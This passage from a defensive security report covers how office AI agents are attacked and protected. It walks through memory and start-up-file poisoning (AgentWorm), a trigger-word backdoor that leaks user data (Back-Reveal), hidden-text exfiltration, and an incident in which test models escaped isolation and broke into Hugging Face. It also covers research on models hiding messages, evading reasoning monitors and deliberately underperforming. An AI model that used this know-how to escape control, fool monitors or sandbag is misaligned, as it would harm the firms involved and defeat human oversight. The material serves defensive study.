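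The two memory systems with the best recall were also affected most often after a long history. A system that retrieves more past content will tend to retrieve more poisoned content too. The trade-off isn't strict, since Graphiti recalled more than Letta and Mem0 but was affected less often than Mem0.

### AgentWorm and start-up files

A start-up file is a better place to hide malicious instructions than a memory record, because the harness loads the file in every session, while a search can miss the record. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *AgentWorm*, attacked such files in OpenClaw, a widely used open-source agent framework, on an isolated test network. The attacker uses a message, a web link or an add-on skill to get an agent to write instructions into its own start-up file. After a restart, the agent carries out the instructions and passes them on to other agents it talks to. They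 counted an attack as successful only if all three steps worked.

Across 2,250 trials with five models, 63% of attacks succeeded, ranging from 40% for Kimi-K2.5 to 84% for MiniMax-M2.5. Skills were the most effective attack route, with an 82% success rate. In 90 further trials, no agent had removed the instructions from the file after five restarts.

They then tested defences on four of the models, where the attack success rate without defences was 0.65. Written warnings in the agent's instructions helped only a little. General advice to be careful lowered the rate to 0.55, and telling the agent to treat outside content as data lowered it to 0.53. The most specific warning, which forbade the agent to change its own files at the request of outsiders, still left the rate at 0.37. The warning and the planted instructions often ended up in the same file, where the model gave them equal authority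 and tended to follow whichever was more concrete.

Allowing only a few harmless commands stopped every payload from running. The resulting attack success rate of zero is misleading, because the instructions still reached the start-up file in 75% of trials, compared with 79% without the defence. The restriction didn't cover OpenClaw's file-writing tool, which is separate from its command line. An agent with these instructions in its start-up file does no visible damage, but it can infect other agents and may do harm itself if someone later relaxes the restriction.

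Sandboxing reduced completions of the full infection chain to zero. The sandbox discards changes to the start-up file when the session ends, so the instructions don't persist, whatever the model does. But none of the 82 public OpenClaw configurations that Zhang and colleagues could read had sandboxing turned on. Published configurations may not be typical, though private ones seem unlikely to be much safer.

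### Two incidents

An instruction to wipe files and cloud resources got into the Amazon Q extension through its build system and shipped in July 2025. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) explains that the build system held an access token with overly broad permissions. An attacker used the token to add code to the public source, and the release process automatically included it in version 1.84.0.

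According to Tenable's *CVE-2025-8217*, the injected code ran when the extension started, but the syntax error stopped it from reaching the agent. A more careful attacker would probably have got further. AWS concluded that the code had changed nothing in any customer's environment. The company revoked the token, issued a clean version and told users to remove every copy of the old one, including derivatives, because existing installations still contained the code.

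In the second incident, on 19 May 2026, an attacker used a compromised account to publish malicious versions of about 323 packages on npm, a public library of JavaScript code. Carlsen-Phelan's *Mini Shai-Hulud targets AI coding agents* reports that the malware stole credentials and then wrote a start-up hook into the settings of Claude Code. A hook is a command that the harness runs automatically, in this case at the start of every session. The malware added a similar entry for the editor VS Code. Whenever a developer opened the project, the hook stole credentials again and looked for other projects to infect, without showing anything on screen. No step of the attack depended on a model. Expel's *Mini Shai Hulud* reports that a wave beginning on 11 May, which hit more than 170 packages, also wrote hooks into the settings of both programs.

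The trigger was the start of a session. Because the hook runs before the model has read anything, clean weights, an input filter and a probe would not have stopped it. Deleting the bad package did not remove the hook from the settings. OpenSourceMalware found that the malware copied its files into up to fifty branches (parallel versions of the code) in each repository, so a developer who cleaned only the main branch could bring it back by switching to another.

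### Defences and what they cost

If the harness records where each memory entry came from, it can treat a note based on a stranger's email differently from one the office manager dictated. That record has to stay with the text when the agent rewrites it. In Yang and colleagues' plain-wording tests, 18% to 40% of the later sessions that retrieved the poison got at least some of it from copies made after the original entry. If the harness labels such a copy as the agent's own work, it loses track of where the text came from.

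A label also has to limit what the agent may do. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) tests a system in which a value from an untrusted source, such as an address, can't direct a consequential action until the system has raised the value's trust level. The system blocked all 1,152 attacks, which followed four published methods, while 38.2% succeeded against undefended agents. Tracking the origin of entries without this rule gave no protection against one of the methods, which sent data to an attacker's address. That method succeeded 78.5% of the time with or without the tracking.

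The system completed 264 of 384 ordinary tasks, as many as the undefended agent. It completed fewer when the researchers removed the step that raises trust. An office would need a dependable way to raise trust in every new supplier and address, and the benchmark probably understates the work involved.

Restricting what the agent may save is simpler. Matsuoka recommends that untrusted content never create memories that set policy or grant permission, and that low-trust entries expire. The office agent could then learn from an email that a supplier has moved, but not that archive migrations end with deleting the backups. However, some legitimate instructions arrive by email, and the manager would have to repeat them to the agent.

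Filters that judge the content of a memory are less dependable. *MemPoison* (2026) tested ten agents. Attacks corrupted behaviour in 55% to 67% of cases without a defence, and in an average of 27% with a method that sanitises memory. With that method, the rate was 8% for the easiest attacks and 37% for the hardest. According to Yang and colleagues, *MemPoison* also found that such filters admit records that become harmful only in combination or after a later trigger.

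Instructing the model not to save anything just because a document says to has little downside, since the models that Pulipaka and colleagues tested still saved what users directly asked them to. Their best-performing instruction cut the rate at which Kimi-K2.6 saved false preferences from 95% to 6.2%, but an attack adapted to the instruction raised it back to 64.6%.

The firm can protect start-up files more strictly by making them read-only to the agent and having the harness check a digital signature before loading them. This would have blocked the infections in AgentWorm. It would also block malicious hooks, unless the malware could use an account with permission to change and re-sign the settings. But the agent could no longer improve its own instructions, and every change would have to wait for someone with the signing key.

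A signature shows who issued a file, not whether the file is safe. The bad version of Amazon Q went through the official release process, so a valid signature would only have made it look more trustworthy. Asking users whether they trust a project has a similar weakness. AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) describes a later flaw in the software behind Amazon Q that let commands in a malicious project's configuration files run automatically once the user agreed to trust the project.

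The harness can also recheck authority when the agent acts on a stored rule, so that a note in memory never counts as permission. If a note calls for deleting backups, the harness checks whether the manager's current request allows that, and otherwise refuses or asks. This works however the rule got into memory, but it interrupts the routine jobs that memory was supposed to make easier. Zhang and colleagues found an OpenClaw user who reported losing 20 to 30 minutes a day to the tool's approval system and downgraded to avoid it.

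After an incident, the firm has to reset every store that could hold the rule. Matsuoka advises first revoking credentials and stopping synchronisation, so that the agent can't do more damage and other agents can't send the rule back. The firm should then rebuild memory, search indexes, summaries, saved procedures, start-up files, extensions and hooks from protected sources. Restoring last week's memory backup isn't enough, because it may also contain the rule.

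Of the defences, this is the most burdensome if the firm hasn't recorded where each note came from. If the poisoned email arrived in March and nobody discovers it until June, the firm must discard three months of notes or check them by hand. With good records, it could remove only the notes that derive from that email.

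## Tool permissions, isolation and recovery

Suppose the email about the archive migration arrives, every earlier check misses it, and the office agent proposes to delete the projects folder and its backups. The harness can still block the deletion, and the person who wrote the blocking rule didn't need to know that a trigger existed.

A permission gate decides whether an agent may take a specific action, such as deleting a particular folder. This is a much narrower question than what a model might do under conditions nobody has listed, which is what a search for backdoors has to address. Matsuoka notes that software can decide permissions by fixed rules, as in any conventional security decision. In the conditional policy, the gate restricts the action $a$ regardless of the trigger test $T$, so it works equally well against a planted backdoor, an accident of training, a poisoned note and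 a prompt injection. It also stops a deletion that a sound model proposes by mistake.

This works only if the agent cannot bypass the gate. Matsuoka says the gate has to cover every alias of a tool, the command line, connectors to other services, background hooks, automatic retries and configuration changes. A list of permissions in the model's instructions cannot replace the gate, because the model may not follow it.

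### Five conditions for a data leak

Matsuoka breaks a leak down into five conditions, all of which have to hold:

$$
\text{leak} = S \land T \land A \land E \land R .
$$

- $S$: the agent can reach a secret.
- $T$: the trigger is present.
- $A$: the agent has the authority to propose or carry out the necessary action.
- $E$: the system allows some way out for the data.
- $R$: an attacker can receive the data and decode it.

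The symbol $\land$ means "and", so removing any one condition prevents the leak. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, Zhang and Pei (2026) built and tested Back-Reveal, an attack that shows how the conditions work together.

Researchers fine-tuned three open models with 7 to 20 billion parameters, as an attacker might before offering them online as specialist assistants for livestreamers, carers or students. The triggers were ordinary words from each field, such as "memory" and "care" in the same request. A triggered agent first called its memory tool, which returned details such as the user's name and location. It then encoded these details in the web address of what looked like a routine search request and sent it to the attacker's server, while still giving the user a helpful answer.

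In Zhang and Pei's sandbox tests with invented user data, triggered agents read the stored memory and then made a request to an outside server in 94.3% to 98.8% of cases, depending on the model, the field and the number of trigger words. The same backdoor would have leaked nothing from an agent that had no stored memory or could not contact unknown servers.

| Condition | In Back-Reveal | What would remove it |
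|---|---|---|
| Secret within reach | The memory tool returned stored personal details | Keeping those details out of tasks that don't need them |
| Trigger | A few ordinary words in the user's request | Nothing reliable |
| Authority | One session could both read memory and send web requests | Blocking outside requests once a session has read private data |
| Way out | Requests could go to any server | A list of approved servers |
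| Receiver | The attacker's server posed as a search service | Little that the victim can do |

Zhang and Pei recommend limiting an agent's permissions and outbound connections, and inspecting outgoing requests for long encoded strings, but they haven't tested any of these controls. Even without a test, there is a strong case for allowing connections only to approved servers, since data can't reach a server that the network refuses to contact. The list of approved servers has to be strict, because an attacker can collect the data from any listed site where anyone can post text.

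The two filters tested, NeMo Guardrails and LLM Guard, checked the text that the attacker's server sent back, which the attacker could use to get the agent to draw more information out of the user. When this text contained an explicit instruction to ask for the user's location, it got past both the search ranking and the filter 40% of the time with NeMo Guardrails and 27% with LLM Guard. When the instruction was rewritten as a factual remark that network speed varies by region, those rates rose to 87% and 81%. Neither filter inspected the outgoing request that carried the data out, so these results don't show how well a filter placed there would work.

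*Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, an issue brief from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, warns of a "lethal trifecta": an agent that can read private data, take in text from untrusted sources and send information to the outside world. A popular rule of thumb is never to let one agent do all three. The rule makes sense against prompt injection, which needs untrusted content to carry the instruction, but it isn't strict enough for a model that may have a backdoor. In Back-Reveal, the trigger was in the user's own request, so the attack needed only access to private data and a way to send it out.

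Where the firm enforces its list of approved servers also matters. Matsuoka describes ShadowLeak, a demonstration against ChatGPT's Deep Research feature in which hidden text in an email led the agent to send inbox data to an outside address. The request left from OpenAI's servers, so a firewall at the victim's office could have missed it. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025, and Matsuoka reports no evidence of real victims.

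### Rules over tool names and arguments

The principle of least privilege is to give an agent only the permissions its task requires, but these vary between tasks. The office agent needs to send messages when the manager asks it to tell staff about a meeting, but not when the manager asks for a summary of the morning's mail. A fixed list of permissions broad enough for every task would leave an attacker many to exploit.

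Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe a system that adjusts the list to the task. Each rule names a tool, sets conditions on its arguments, and either allows or forbids the call. One rule might let the office agent send messages, but only to staff. When the agent proposes a call, Progent works through these steps:

1. It finds the rules for that tool and applies the ones that forbid calls first.
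2. If none of them matches, it looks for a rule that allows the call.
3. If it finds no such rule, it refuses the call and returns an error message, so that the agent can carry on with the rest of the task.

A language model drafts the rules from the user's request, before the agent has read anything else, and revises them as the agent learns more. A malicious email could influence these revisions, so a separate program compares the old rules with the new ones. If $A(P)$ is the set of calls that the rules $P$ allow, new rules $P'$ take effect automatically only when

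$$
A(P') \subseteq A(P),
$$

which means that they allow nothing the old rules did not. Anything broader needs approval. The comparison is a matter of logic and involves no language model, so an email that fools the drafting model still can't quietly widen the agent's permissions.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and workplace-chat tasks with injected instructions. The attack success rate fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, and on a second benchmark, ASB, from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agent completed about as many ordinary tasks on both benchmarks as it did without Progent. When a person reviewed the rules on AgentDojo, no attack succeeded, and only 6% of revisions were requests for broader permissions.

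Progent's main results come from a setting that automatically approved every request for broader permissions, to imitate a careless user. This is a harsh test in one respect, and the low attack rate is encouraging. But automatic approval also meant that the guarantee against wider permissions didn't apply, and that much of the protection came from a language model drafting sensible rules. In that setting, Progent isn't strictly a permission gate, since a model can change the rules.

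The distinction matters for backdoors. Shi and colleagues assume that the attacker can't alter the agent's model. If the firm used the office agent's own model to draft its rules, a trigger in the manager's request could lead the model both to propose the deletion and to draft a rule allowing it. Progent also has general rules that people write by hand and that the drafted rules can't override, so a general rule against bulk deletion would hold whatever the model drafted.

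### Separating untrusted text from decisions

CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, controls how information flows through the agent. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. Suppose the office manager asks the agent to find Bob's address in some messages and send Bob the time of a meeting.

1. A privileged model reads only the manager's request and writes a plan as a short program.
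2. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the messages and extracts Bob's address.
3. An interpreter runs the program and calls the tools. It tags every value with its source and with the people who may read it.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against the firm's policies and allows or refuses the call.

A malicious message can't add a step to the plan, because the model that writes the plan never reads it. The message could still cause the quarantined model to return the attacker's address instead of Bob's, which the tags are meant to catch.

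According to Matsuoka, CaMeL completed 67% of AgentDojo's tasks with its security property enforced. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes task performance as comparable to that without the defence, but Shi and colleagues list reduced usefulness among CaMeL's drawbacks, along with the need to rebuild the agent's internals.

Microsoft's FIDES uses the same separation more selectively. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) traces both designs to a pattern that Simon Willison proposed in 2023. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give every piece of data two labels. The integrity label records whether the data is trusted, and the confidentiality label records who may read it. Data made from several sources takes the stricter label. For a summary $z$ of two documents $x$ and $y$,

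$$
\text{readers}(z) = \text{readers}(x) \cap \text{readers}(y) .
$$

If the manager and the accountant may read one document, and the manager and a supplier may read another, only the manager may read a summary of both.

When an email arrives, FIDES stores the untrusted text in a variable and shows the main model only the variable's name. The model can forward the email without reading it. It can also have a quarantined model answer a closed question, such as whether the email asks for a meeting, and a yes-or-no answer has almost no room for a hidden instruction. If the main model opens the full text, FIDES marks the whole session as untrusted, and its policy checks then block consequential actions such as bank transfers.

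Costa and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. They counted 152 successful injections against an ordinary agent. Hiding the text without the policy checks reduced this to 21. With the checks on, no injection succeeded, even against the ordinary agent. The checks therefore provide the security, and hiding the text lets the agent complete more tasks while they are on. The table gives the share of tasks completed without an attack.

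| Tasks | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Workplace chat | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Averaged equally across the four areas, completion falls from 84% to 42% when the checks are added to the ordinary agent, and FIDES raises it only to 50%. The paper's introduction reports a loss of only 6.3% from hiding text without the checks, but its GPT-4o results show an average drop of 24 percentage points. GPT-4o is an old model, and FIDES's lead over the ordinary agent with checks grew from 8 to 16 points with OpenAI's o1, so the loss with FIDES is probably smaller with current models.

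The perfect security result was also partly due to the set-up. Costa and colleagues labelled a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. A firm has to guess which fields an attacker might use, and a field wrongly labelled as trusted would let an injection through.

### The same designs against a backdoored model

CaMeL and FIDES are defences against prompt injection, and Costa and colleagues explicitly treat the model as trusted. How well the two defences would work against a backdoor in the model's weights depends on where the trigger appears.

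If the trigger appears in an email, CaMeL and FIDES should help a good deal. CaMeL's planning model never reads the email, so the trigger can't affect the plan. The quarantined model does read it and may well be triggered, but it has no tools. FIDES gives the same protection as long as the main model doesn't open the text.

If the trigger is today's date or is in the manager's own request, the planning model will read it and may write a harmful plan. An integrity check would pass that plan, because no untrusted text influenced it. In CaMeLoT, any fixed value that the planning model writes into the program counts as trusted, so an attacker's address would also pass. A confidentiality check could still block the data from being sent, since the attacker isn't one of the data's permitted readers.

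Deleting the projects folder would pass both checks because it reveals nothing and follows from a trusted request. To prevent this, the firm needs a rule that the agent may not delete folders in bulk, no matter who seems to have asked.

### Sandboxes and credentials

A sandbox can limit which files, programs and networks the agent's code can reach, and one stopped the full chain of infection in the AgentWorm tests. But sandboxes are too coarse to prevent some misuse of permitted actions. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of a system that permits outgoing mail, where an injected prompt can still make the agent send sensitive data in a plausible email. A sandbox can allow or block mail as a whole, while CaMeL can check what each email contains and where its contents came from.

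OpenClaw's security guidance, which Matsuoka summarises, recommends using a separate, isolated agent to read untrusted content, although OpenClaw's sandbox is off by default. The office firm could have one agent that reads incoming mail and has no passwords, and another that files documents and never reads the mail directly.

Scoped credentials are keys that work only for certain actions, and often only for a short time. The service at the other end enforces these limits, which is an advantage over a gate in the harness. If the office agent finds a way around the gate through a command line, the file server will still refuse to delete anything if the agent's key permits only reading and moving. The Frontier Model Forum suggests going further by granting each permission only when a task needs it and revoking it straight afterwards, but notes that this is awkward for recurring jobs such as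 a daily calendar update.

Broad credentials are dangerous even when nothing is wrong with the agent. In August 2025, attackers compromised Nx, a set of software packages for programmers. As Matsuoka recounts, the malware searched victims' computers for credentials and published what it found through the victims' own accounts. It also looked for the command-line versions of Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q, and tried to start them with their approval prompts turned off so that they would help it find sensitive files. The models had no backdoor, and nobody had poisoned their memory. Security engineers use the term "confused deputy" for a program that uses its legitimate authority on behalf of the wrong party.

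Any program that started one of these tools could switch off its approval prompts, so the prompts were not true permission gates. A true gate would have to sit where the malware couldn't change it. Even then it would have been only a partial defence, because the malware was already running on the victims' computers and could search them without an agent's help. Keeping fewer valuable credentials on those computers would have protected against searches by either the malware or an agent.

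### What fixed rules miss

A rule applies only to the cases its author thought of. If the firm forbids the office agent to delete files but lets it edit them, the agent can still erase the contents of every file. The defenders in AgentWorm made a similar mistake when they restricted the command line but left a separate file-writing tool open. Shi and colleagues found that most of Progent's failures on ASB involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. They doubt that a person could have told the malicious tools from the legitimate ones without knowing which to trust. Progent also can't control tools built into the agent when it is installed the easiest way.

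Tools can also change after the firm has approved them. Matsuoka describes the "rug pull", in which a tool's provider shows a harmless description at first and replaces it later. The agent's model reads these descriptions, so the provider can use the new one to instruct it to misuse other tools that the firm trusts. One remedy is to record the approved description and require new approval whenever the tool's description changes.

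An agent can do harm without breaking any rules. If it may choose between suppliers, it can favour the attacker's product, and Shi and colleagues say that Progent can't prevent this. It can also hide secrets in ordinary prose. In the TrojanStego experiment, which Matsuoka reviews, fine-tuned models hid a 32-bit secret in normal-looking text. A receiver who knew the encoding recovered it with 87% accuracy from one text and over 97% from three. Thirty-two bits is about four characters, enough for a short code but not for a client list. Rules about who can receive messages wouldn't stop the leak if the attacker is on the firm's mailing list.

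Chu argues that harm from agents often comes from a combination of actions, each of which the agent was authorised to take. Deleting last year's projects folder may be fine after a backup and disastrous before one. CaMeL's policies look at one tool call at a time, so they don't naturally express rules about order. Nikolaou and colleagues' extension, CaMeLoT, checks the whole plan before any tool runs. A rule that the agent must not delete until it has made a backup would look like this:

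$$
\mathbf{A}\,[\,\neg\,\text{delete}\ \ \mathbf{U}\ \ \text{backup}\,] .
$$

$\mathbf{A}$ means "on every possible path through the plan", $\neg$ means "not", and $\mathbf{U}$ means "until". CaMeLoT turns the plan into a map of steps, branches and loops, and a program called a model checker looks for a path that breaks the rule. If it finds one, the planning model receives a description of that path and can repair the plan. The map allows each loop to run any number of times, so CaMeLoT sometimes rejects a safe plan. CaMeLoT also helps only if someone at the firm thought of the rule about backups.

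The Frontier Model Forum suggests adding classifiers because fixed controls alone may not balance security and usefulness well. A rule strict enough to prevent every harmful edit would also prevent most useful ones. This is a good reason to reserve fixed rules for the few actions that would be hard to undo.

### When the agent can break its isolation

A sandbox is software, so a capable enough model may find a flaw in it. This happened in a real incident in July 2026. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes how models in internal tests of their hacking ability got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet, then broke into other systems.

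Matsuoka's account draws on reports from OpenAI and Hugging Face, which hosts many of the world's open models and datasets. OpenAI had disabled its usual classifiers and reduced the models' refusals for a test in which they had to solve security challenges. The models looked for another way to succeed. They exploited a previously unknown flaw in internal software and worked their way to a machine with internet access. From there, they used exposed credentials and outside accounts to reach Hugging Face, where they opened customer data that apparently related to the challenges. No person directed the individual steps.

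Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an intrusion that an autonomous agent system carried out from start to finish. The company found unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July and lost access on 13 July. The whole campaign lasted about four and a half days and involved about 17,600 actions. Dubach also warns against treating the often-quoted figure of five customer datasets as the full extent of the intrusion, because it covers only the customer content that Hugging Face identified.

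This misbehaviour was not triggered, and nobody has suggested that the models had a backdoor, but a triggered agent with the same skills could try the same things. When one outside channel stopped working, the agents switched to another, which is a good reason to list the destinations an agent may contact instead of those it may not. Some inner defences worked. The agents got permission to write to some of Hugging Face's source code and tried to use its automated build system to get more credentials, but fixed policies on what that system could run blocked this.

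*OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face closed both entry paths, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced its credentials. OpenAI tightened its network restrictions and confined its tests more strictly, which it expected to slow its research while it fixed the flaws.

Isolation can also be missing without anyone noticing. After the incident, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own security test runs and, Matsuoka reports, found three cases in which models had broken into the systems of real organisations. A misunderstanding with a partner had left the models connected to the internet, though their instructions said they had no access, so they reached these systems without escaping a sandbox. A firm should therefore test its sandbox by trying to connect to external systems from inside it.

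*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026), which Matsuoka reviews, tested how far a worm driven by a language model could spread through an isolated laboratory network of 33 machines. The worm worked out how to attack each machine as it went, instead of using one fixed method. Over fifteen seven-day runs, it found an average of 31.3 vulnerabilities, gained elevated access to 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4. It also used public security warnings to exploit three flaws that had become known only after the model's training data ended.

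The researchers had made the network vulnerable on purpose, and the experiment doesn't show that such a worm could go unnoticed on an ordinary company network. Taking over weak machines is also a different task from escaping a well-built sandbox. But people find flaws in sandboxes too, and a model that reads the warnings could use any flaws the firm hasn't fixed, so a sandbox that held last year may not hold today.

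Wherever the agent's work allows it, the firm should prefer controls that remove access entirely, such as not issuing a credential or leaving a network cable unplugged. These have no flaw to exploit, whereas a sandbox has to withstand attack. The office agent doesn't need a command line to sort mail, and without one it has far fewer ways to attack its sandbox.

### Protected backups and recovery

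If the agent does delete the projects folder, the firm can restore it from a backup, provided the agent couldn't delete the backup too. Matsuoka recommends keeping the backup credentials away from ordinary agents, storing versions that nobody can alter, and keeping at least one copy offline or under separate administration. The agent also mustn't be able to change how long the system keeps old versions, or it could make all the backups expire without deleting them itself.

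The firm should revoke the agent's credentials before restoring the folder, as it would after a memory attack, because an agent that still has its credentials and its trigger can delete the folder again. Matsuoka also advises blocking the agent's outside connections, making shared storage read-only and isolating the affected machines. The firm can do all this without knowing what the trigger was or where the rule is. Investigators then need logs from a place the agent couldn't write to. Once they have cleaned or rebuilt the weights, memory and settings, the firm should test the agent with harmless bait and then restore its network and messaging access in stages.

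Even with nightly backups, a firm of forty people could lose a full day's work. Slow damage is harder to repair than a sudden deletion. If the agent changes a few figures in the accounts every week and the firm keeps versions for 30 days, every remaining version may contain errors by the time someone notices.

A leak can't be undone. The firm can change a stolen password, but it can't make a client list secret again. As long as the old versions of files are safe, the firm can therefore give the office agent somewhat more freedom to move and edit files than to send information outside the firm.

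## Automated monitoring of an agent's actions

The office agent has to edit files and message people to do its job, and no fixed rule can identify in advance which edits and messages will do harm. Monitoring is meant to cover these cases. A monitor is software that reads what the agent is doing, or has done, and blocks an action or raises an alarm when something looks wrong.

### Before, during and after

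If the monitor runs before each action, the harness holds the proposed tool call until the monitor returns a verdict. This can prevent harm, but it slows the agent down, and the monitor can't take into account anything that happens later. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes such a monitor, which the company built for its own tests. When a model tries to break out of a test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, the monitor blocks the tool call, ends the task and alerts a person.

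A monitor can also watch a task as it runs and stop it partway, though this doesn't undo the actions already taken. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a system that monitors all internal work in which the company's Astra models use tools, and pages staff, who can stop the work. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company has added similar monitoring to customers' use of tools, which requires significant computation.

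Monitoring after a task ends can be slower and more thorough than live monitoring, and can compare thousands of records. It can't prevent an agent's first harmful deletion, but it may prevent later ones. Until this summer, Anthropic generally checked its evaluations through automated reviews of a sample of transcripts, although it monitored some high-risk evaluations live.

### What the monitor reads

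| Evidence | Where it comes from | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | The agent's model | What the agent may be about to do, and why |
| Replies and reports | The agent's model | What the agent says it did |
| Tool calls | The agent's model, then the harness that runs them | What the agent tried to do |
| Tool results | The tool, or whoever wrote the email or web page | What the agent learned |
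| System logs | The file server, operating system or network | What changed, and where data went |

A compromised agent produces its own reasoning and replies, so either may be false. The SilentCall agents, for example, uploaded credentials and reported only the legitimate work. The agent also writes its tool calls, but the harness executes them as written, so they are better evidence of what it did. System logs are better still, provided the agent's credentials don't let it change them.

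### How rules and judges reach a verdict

A pattern-matching rule searches the text of a proposed action for a fixed pattern, such as a command that deletes a folder and its contents. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested a set of 174 such rules. A rule that matches returns "allow", "warn", "block" or "review", which passes the decision to a person. The same text always gets the same verdict, and anyone can look up which rule produced it.

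The rules missed about 6% of the harmful actions in each of two collections. The developers had tuned the rules on one of these collections and added rules after seeing failures on the other. The rules missed 52.9% of the harmful actions in a third collection, which covered cloud accounts, databases and other areas they weren't written for.

An LLM judge doesn't rely on matching patterns, so it can flag a harmful command that nobody has written a rule for. Yang's judges received the type of action, the tool, the content and the parameters, rated five kinds of risk, and then chose one of the same four verdicts. Three judges in the main test each raised false alarms on between 4 and 18 of 379 harmless actions, or about 1% to 5%.

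These rates can change a lot with the judge's setup. In an earlier run, a judge recorded as Claude Sonnet 4.6 raised 6 false alarms on the same actions. When Yang ran that version again with different instructions and a different way of delivering the cases, it raised 76. Judging cases one at a time instead of in batches of ten changed 10% to 16% of verdicts. In 50 of 112 batches, the provider also replaced the model Yang had requested for one of the judges with a different one, usually with no sign except a field in the call record. A firm that relies on a judge should log which model gave each verdict, and test the judge again when the model or the instructions change.

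### How much written reasoning reveals

Many models write out their reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they act. If the office agent writes "the email mentions a Friday cutoff, so I should delete the backups", a monitor can raise an alarm before the agent deletes them. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) defines monitorability as how accurately a monitor can predict a chosen property of an agent's actions. The definition comes from OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan and colleagues). Other researchers now widely use the tests from that paper.

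*The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) ran six of these tests on 12 models. Some ask whether the reasoning reveals the steps a task needs, and others whether it predicts a property of the final response. Intervention tests come closest to the problem of triggers. Researchers give the model the same question with and without some outside influence, such as a hint, and check whether a monitor can detect the influence in the reasoning. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) does this with 30 responses of each kind per question. The usual score, as *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) defines it, is

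$$
\text{score} = \text{share of real cases caught} \times \text{share of other cases correctly passed} .
$$

A monitor that catches 90% of influenced responses and wrongly flags 5% of the others scores 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.86.

In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (October 2025), Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues scored several leading models on whether a person could follow their reasoning and whether it contained everything needed to reach the answer. The models did well on both, which was fairly encouraging. But the scores measured the models' default behaviour, and Emmons and colleagues say that this doesn't replace testing models that are trying to evade a monitor.

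A common argument holds that reasoning is trustworthy when the model can't reach its answer without it. Bürger and colleagues tested this on difficult tasks, including medical diagnosis. Suppose a model gives the correct diagnosis in a share $p_1$ of responses when the record states the patient's sex, and in a share $p_0$ when it doesn't. Then sex must have influenced at least this share of the correct responses:

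$$
R = \frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1} .
$$

If $p_1$ is 50% and $p_0$ is 40%, $R$ is 20%, so at least a fifth of the written reasoning should mention the patient's sex as a reason. Bürger and colleagues then kept only cases in which the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the answer without reasoning. In those cases, sex influenced at least 19% of correct responses and a clinical attribute influenced at least 24%, yet the reasoning almost never mentioned either.

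Their explanation is that a model may need written reasoning for a task but not for the part the monitor checks. The office agent might have to reason at length to sort fifty emails, but not to react to two words in one of them. Bürger and colleagues expect written reasoning to become reliable when a model has to spend many consecutive steps on the part being monitored. Deleting a folder takes one tool call, so a triggered deletion is probably among the cases where written reasoning helps the monitor least.

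The results for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, support the same conclusion. OpenAI found it less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the company as saying that Astra is less monitorable at most output lengths, even when the monitor has the full context.

OpenAI told the models to carry out a hidden sabotage task during ordinary coding work. Monitors that read only the reasoning missed Astra's sabotage far more often than Sol's. Monitors that could read the actions missed much less, and one that read everything, with a threshold that allowed many false alarms, missed almost nothing. In another test, Astra had instructions to attack a decoy system. A monitor that read its reasoning caught every successful attack when Astra had no information about the monitor, but substantially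 fewer when it did. A monitor that read everything caught all the successful attacks.

Monitoring actions helps less when an agent deliberately does its work badly. OpenAI told Astra and Sol to underperform on a multiple-choice test without getting caught. A monitor that read their reasoning detected fewer than 11% of Astra's deliberate errors but nearly all of Sol's. The first stage of OpenAI's production monitor, which had the full record, detected almost none from either model. A deliberate wrong answer looks much like an honest mistake, and an office agent that deliberately put errors into the accounts would pose the same problem.

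OpenAI stresses that most of these findings come from tests that instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra was less likely than Sol to break security restrictions in OpenAI's other tests. This is somewhat reassuring about a model that has not been told to evade monitoring, but less so about a backdoored model, because an attacker who plants a harmful action could also plant an instruction to hide it.

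Astra's ability to hide what it is doing seems limited. When OpenAI gave it secret maths problems that it could solve only by writing out its reasoning, a monitor with the full record always noticed. But models can do more and more without writing anything down. The UK AI Security Institute estimated that, without written reasoning, Astra can solve about half of maths competition problems that represent 30.9 minutes of work, up from 3.6 minutes for Sol. The institute warns that Astra's figure may be too high if the problems were in its training data, and it didn't test whether Astra evades monitors.

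### Anthropic's search through 141,006 runs

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) details the review that followed the Hugging Face intrusion. Among 141,006 runs, Anthropic found three incidents, which comprised six runs. In each, the model's task was to break into a fictional target, but the open internet connection let it reach real ones.

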